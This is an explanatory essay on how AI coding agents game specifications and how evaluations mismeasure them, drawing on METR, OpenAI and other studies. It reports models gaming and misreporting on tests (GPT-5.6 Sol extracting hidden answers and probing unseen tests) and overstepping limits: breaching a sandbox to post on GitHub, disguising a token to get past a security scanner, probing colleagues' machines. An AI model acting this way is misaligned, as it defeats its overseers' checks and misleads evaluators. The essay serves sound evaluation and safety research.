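An agent that made the trivial changes would be gaming its specification. Let *S*(*a*) be the score an action *a* earns, and *U*(*a*) its value to the person who set the task. The agent looks for the action with the highest *S*, and the person hopes this action also has a high *U*. Designers can check whether a high *S* comes with a high *U* only for the actions they think of. Deleting stale branches raises both, so the script looks sound until an agent tries an action that raises only *S*.

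*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and rammed other boats, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

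The CoastRunners agent received only points, so it had no request to misread. A language model usually gets written instructions as well as a score, so researchers can see when it raises the score by breaking the instructions.

### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, so a horizon of ten hours does not mean that the model runs for ten hours. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers estimate the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths:

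*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ).

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the horizon, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The probability of success is one half when *t* equals *h*. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

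METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about tests that it was not supposed to see. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with such attempts:

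| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

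A few disputed attempts at long tasks can have this effect. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at ten-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in four, cheating in three and failing in one. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 50% and the horizon is ten hours. If the researchers discard the three cheating attempts, the rate rises to 80% and the horizon, with *b* fixed at 0.6, to about 100 hours. If they count them as successes, the rate is 87.5% and the horizon, with the same *b*, is about 256 hours. No task in the collection takes anywhere near that long, so these estimates extend the curve far beyond the data.

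METR used the long-term trend and other benchmark results, which OpenAI had shared, to infer that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

Choosing between 11.3 and 270 hours means deciding whether completing the task is enough or the model must also follow the rules. It also raises the question of whether the model understood those rules. A misreading can't easily explain why the model extracted a hidden answer. METR adds that OpenAI had reported attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. A model has little reason to hide something it thinks is allowed.

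But METR also counts using a bug that no instruction mentioned as cheating, and it believes that the exact wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat. In some attempts, the model may have thought a high score was the whole assignment. The overall rate does not separate these from attempts in which the model broke a rule it had understood. A lower rate would also be ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such open misbehaviour, and would worry that a model showing much less of it had learned to avoid detection.

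### Tests that reject correct work

An agent can also fail an exact test after doing what the request asked. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, takes its problems from bug reports and feature requests in open-source projects. The model receives the text of the report or request and the code from before a developer resolved it. Hidden tests then check whether the model's change works and whether it broke anything else. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and released 500 that seemed fair as SWE-bench Verified.

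OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only a particular implementation, although others would have worked. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions the issue had not requested.

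In one issue, a user asks for a program that draws diagrams of code to include the type of each value when the code states it. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A model could make the diagrams show what the user asked for and still fail because it chose another name. Another issue describes a mathematical function that misses one of an equation's solutions. The original developer also fixed two other problems, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the problem described in the issue but failed the tests for the other two.

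In these cases, the tests check a precise requirement that is not the user's or that the model cannot know about. A low score on such a problem is therefore no evidence that the model misunderstood the issue.

Even if the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit are all sound, the 82 flawed ones make up 16.4% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%. METR found less evidence that the tests reject valid changes. It had maintainers of three of the projects review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid change for only one issue.

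That result conflicts with OpenAI's less than it seems. With a sample of 27, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 19%. METR also counted only changes good enough for a maintainer to accept, whereas OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that would reject a correct solution, even one no model had written.

A high score on a flawed problem can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't mention. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software, which it must have encountered in training. A model that understood the issue equally well but had never seen that version would probably have failed.

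OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation later in 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision classed 200 of them as broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task classed 249 as broken. The reviewers tried not to penalise ordinary vagueness, so they did not count a gap in the request as a flaw if a programmer could fill it by studying nearby code.

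Besides overly strict tests and requests that left out necessary requirements, the reviewers found misleading requests and overly lenient tests. The engineers considered lenient tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did in 4.1%. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests, which is close to the agents' figure when lenient tests are excluded.

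Models had nevertheless reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. The best model had failed 144 tasks, so it passed at least 56 of the 200 that the reviewing agents called broken. Lenient tests explain at most about 30 of these passes. The model passed the other 26 or more despite strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, perhaps by guessing well or by knowing the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

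Copying an existing fix is often sensible in ordinary work. It defeats the purpose here only because the task is a test, and an agent could reasonably miss that if nobody told it not to look for existing fixes.

### Code that passes the tests

Work can pass a fair test and still be unfinished, because a test covers only part of what a project's maintainers want. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares passing tests with being ready to use, on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use.

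All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had inadequate documentation, three had problems with formatting or similar conventions, and one did not implement the main function correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing submission, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original work took. The sample is very small, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

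METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) repeats the comparison on a larger scale. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or send back. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the best achievable score and adjusted the models' results accordingly. After this adjustment, the share of the models' changes that maintainers would accept was still about 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests.

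Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed, for reasons ranging from poor style to damage elsewhere in the code and failure to solve the problem. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. Like METR's earlier study, this one used models that are now old.

A maintainer would expect documentation and consistent style even if the issue didn't mention them, so these failures resemble the missing requirements in earlier experiments. But the projects in the 2025 study published their conventions, and the agent could have read them. It may not have realised that the conventions applied to its work, or it may have known but lacked the skill or persistence to follow them all. Neither study provides a way to tell these explanations apart. METR thinks better prompts could probably fix many of the problems, which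 suggests at least some of the missing work was within the models' ability.

### Messier tasks

Most tasks in METR's time-horizon collection have a definite end and an automatic score, which ordinary work often lacks. To estimate how much this matters, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including whether a task was novel, whether it limited the agent's resources, and whether the environment changed as the agent worked. Among tasks that took people equally long, models did worse on the messier ones. However, they were improving at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, and the paper found no sign that progress on the messier ones was levelling off.

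The researchers also read transcripts of failed runs and noticed that agents had particular trouble when they got no clear feedback or had to search for relevant information. Both conditions make misunderstandings more likely to persist, since an agent without feedback may never discover that it misread the request. But other kinds of messiness, such as limited resources, make a task harder even for an agent that understands it perfectly. The ratings combine all these kinds of messiness, so they do not show how much of the loss comes from misunderstanding.

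A smaller comparison in the same paper isolates the value of context somewhat better. METR gave real issues from its own software to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. AI agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would. An issue that looks small to the person who wrote it can therefore be a much larger task for a newcomer, human or AI. A maintainer may think of "clean up the old branches" as a ten-minute job because they already know what each branch is for.

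### Failures that repeat and failures that vary

An agent that makes mistakes might be consistently pursuing a wrong goal, or its mistakes might have no consistent direction. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how the mix of these two kinds of mistakes changes as tasks get harder. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and questions about how a model would respond to situations such as being disconnected. For almost every measurement, they collected at least 30 answers or runs per question.

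They divided each model's error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the error in the model's average behaviour and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and approaches 1 as its mistakes become entirely inconsistent.

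The coding tasks show how the measure works. If a model passes a particular test in a fraction *p* of its runs, its error on that test is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The error-incoherence is therefore

*p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*.

On a single test, a lower success rate means lower error-incoherence. A test that the model passes in 27 of 30 runs has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that it always fails has 0. Across several tests, however, incoherence can rise as success falls. Suppose a model always passes nine tests on a short task and always fails the tenth, and passes each of ten tests on a longer task 80% of the time. Its error rises from 10% on the short task to 20% on the longer one, and the share of that error that comes from variance rises from zero to 80%.

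Hägele and colleagues found a rise of this kind across all the tasks and leading models they measured. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions generally led to longer reasoning, but difficulty does not explain the whole effect. When they divided the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was substantially more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate. A model may also reason for longer because it is already confused, so this result does not prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency.

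In the Qwen3 family (up to 32 billion parameters), larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. However, an agent cannot use averaging to correct an action it has already taken, such as deleting a branch.

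Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will more often look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion depends on measuring errors against a correct target, and they believed their tasks had no serious specification errors. OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified a month later. If a test requires a function name that nobody mentioned, a model will fail it nearly every time, and the method will record a consistent error by the model even though the test is at fault. Removing such tests would probably strengthen the trend, since OpenAI found them among the problems that models often failed. Hägele and colleagues also warn that a training objective that misstates what its designers intended could account for most of the error that remains as models become more capable.

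An agent that fails inconsistently can still have misunderstood the request. An agent that always takes "old" to mean "created long ago" will make the same mistake in every run, which appears as bias, while one that doesn't know what "old" means and picks a different reading each time will produce variance. In AM-Bench, for instance, agents with vague goals often succeeded in one attempt and failed in the next. The results in *The Hot Mess of AI* are evidence against a fixed wrong goal, but they do not rule out misreading.

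### Agents that work alone for hours

The experiments so far stop an agent after a set number of answers or actions, but outside them an agent with a long assignment can keep trying after it meets an obstacle. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when employees tried an internal model that was designed to work on its own for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture.

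In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but contest participants are instructed to submit their results publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

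The goal and the limit in this case were short and clear, but the context contained other instructions that conflicted with the limit. The model may have lost track of the Slack instruction during the long run, as models did with standing requirements in the fifty-turn conversations that Canaverde and colleagues studied. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Alternatively, the model may have concluded that the contest's rules took priority, or it may have remembered the limit and ignored it. OpenAI's account does not show which of these happened.

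The hour spent on the sandbox is easier to interpret. However the model understood the instruction about Slack, it worked to get past a barrier to outside access, which is hard to explain as a misreading of the request. The model could, though, have taken the barrier for a technical fault rather than a deliberate limit.

OpenAI gives clearer evidence in a second case. A model that was supposed to solve a problem noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and tried to retrieve them. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token. The model then disguised the token, and wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. It therefore understood that restriction and disregarded it. It is less certain whether the model also knew that the user wanted an original solution.

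OpenAI paused internal use of the model, trained it to remember instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. OpenAI reports that the training made the model follow its instructions for longer. This suggests that forgetting had caused some of the earlier violations, but the training may also have made the model more likely to obey the instructions it remembered.

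When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, the monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. Some of those it missed resemble the excess scope in short operations. In one, a resource had disappeared, and the model began exploring other machines under its owner's name and tried without success to enter machines belonging to other employees. In another, the model's commands kept hanging, so it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end, but that command timed out before it could run. OpenAI judged these incidents low severity. In both, the model may have understood its task but chosen a poor method, and the short descriptions do not show whether it recognised that it was exceeding its authority.

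Clearer limits would help if a model oversteps its authority by mistake. If it identifies the limits correctly and oversteps them anyway, its developer would need to train it differently or block the actions in software.
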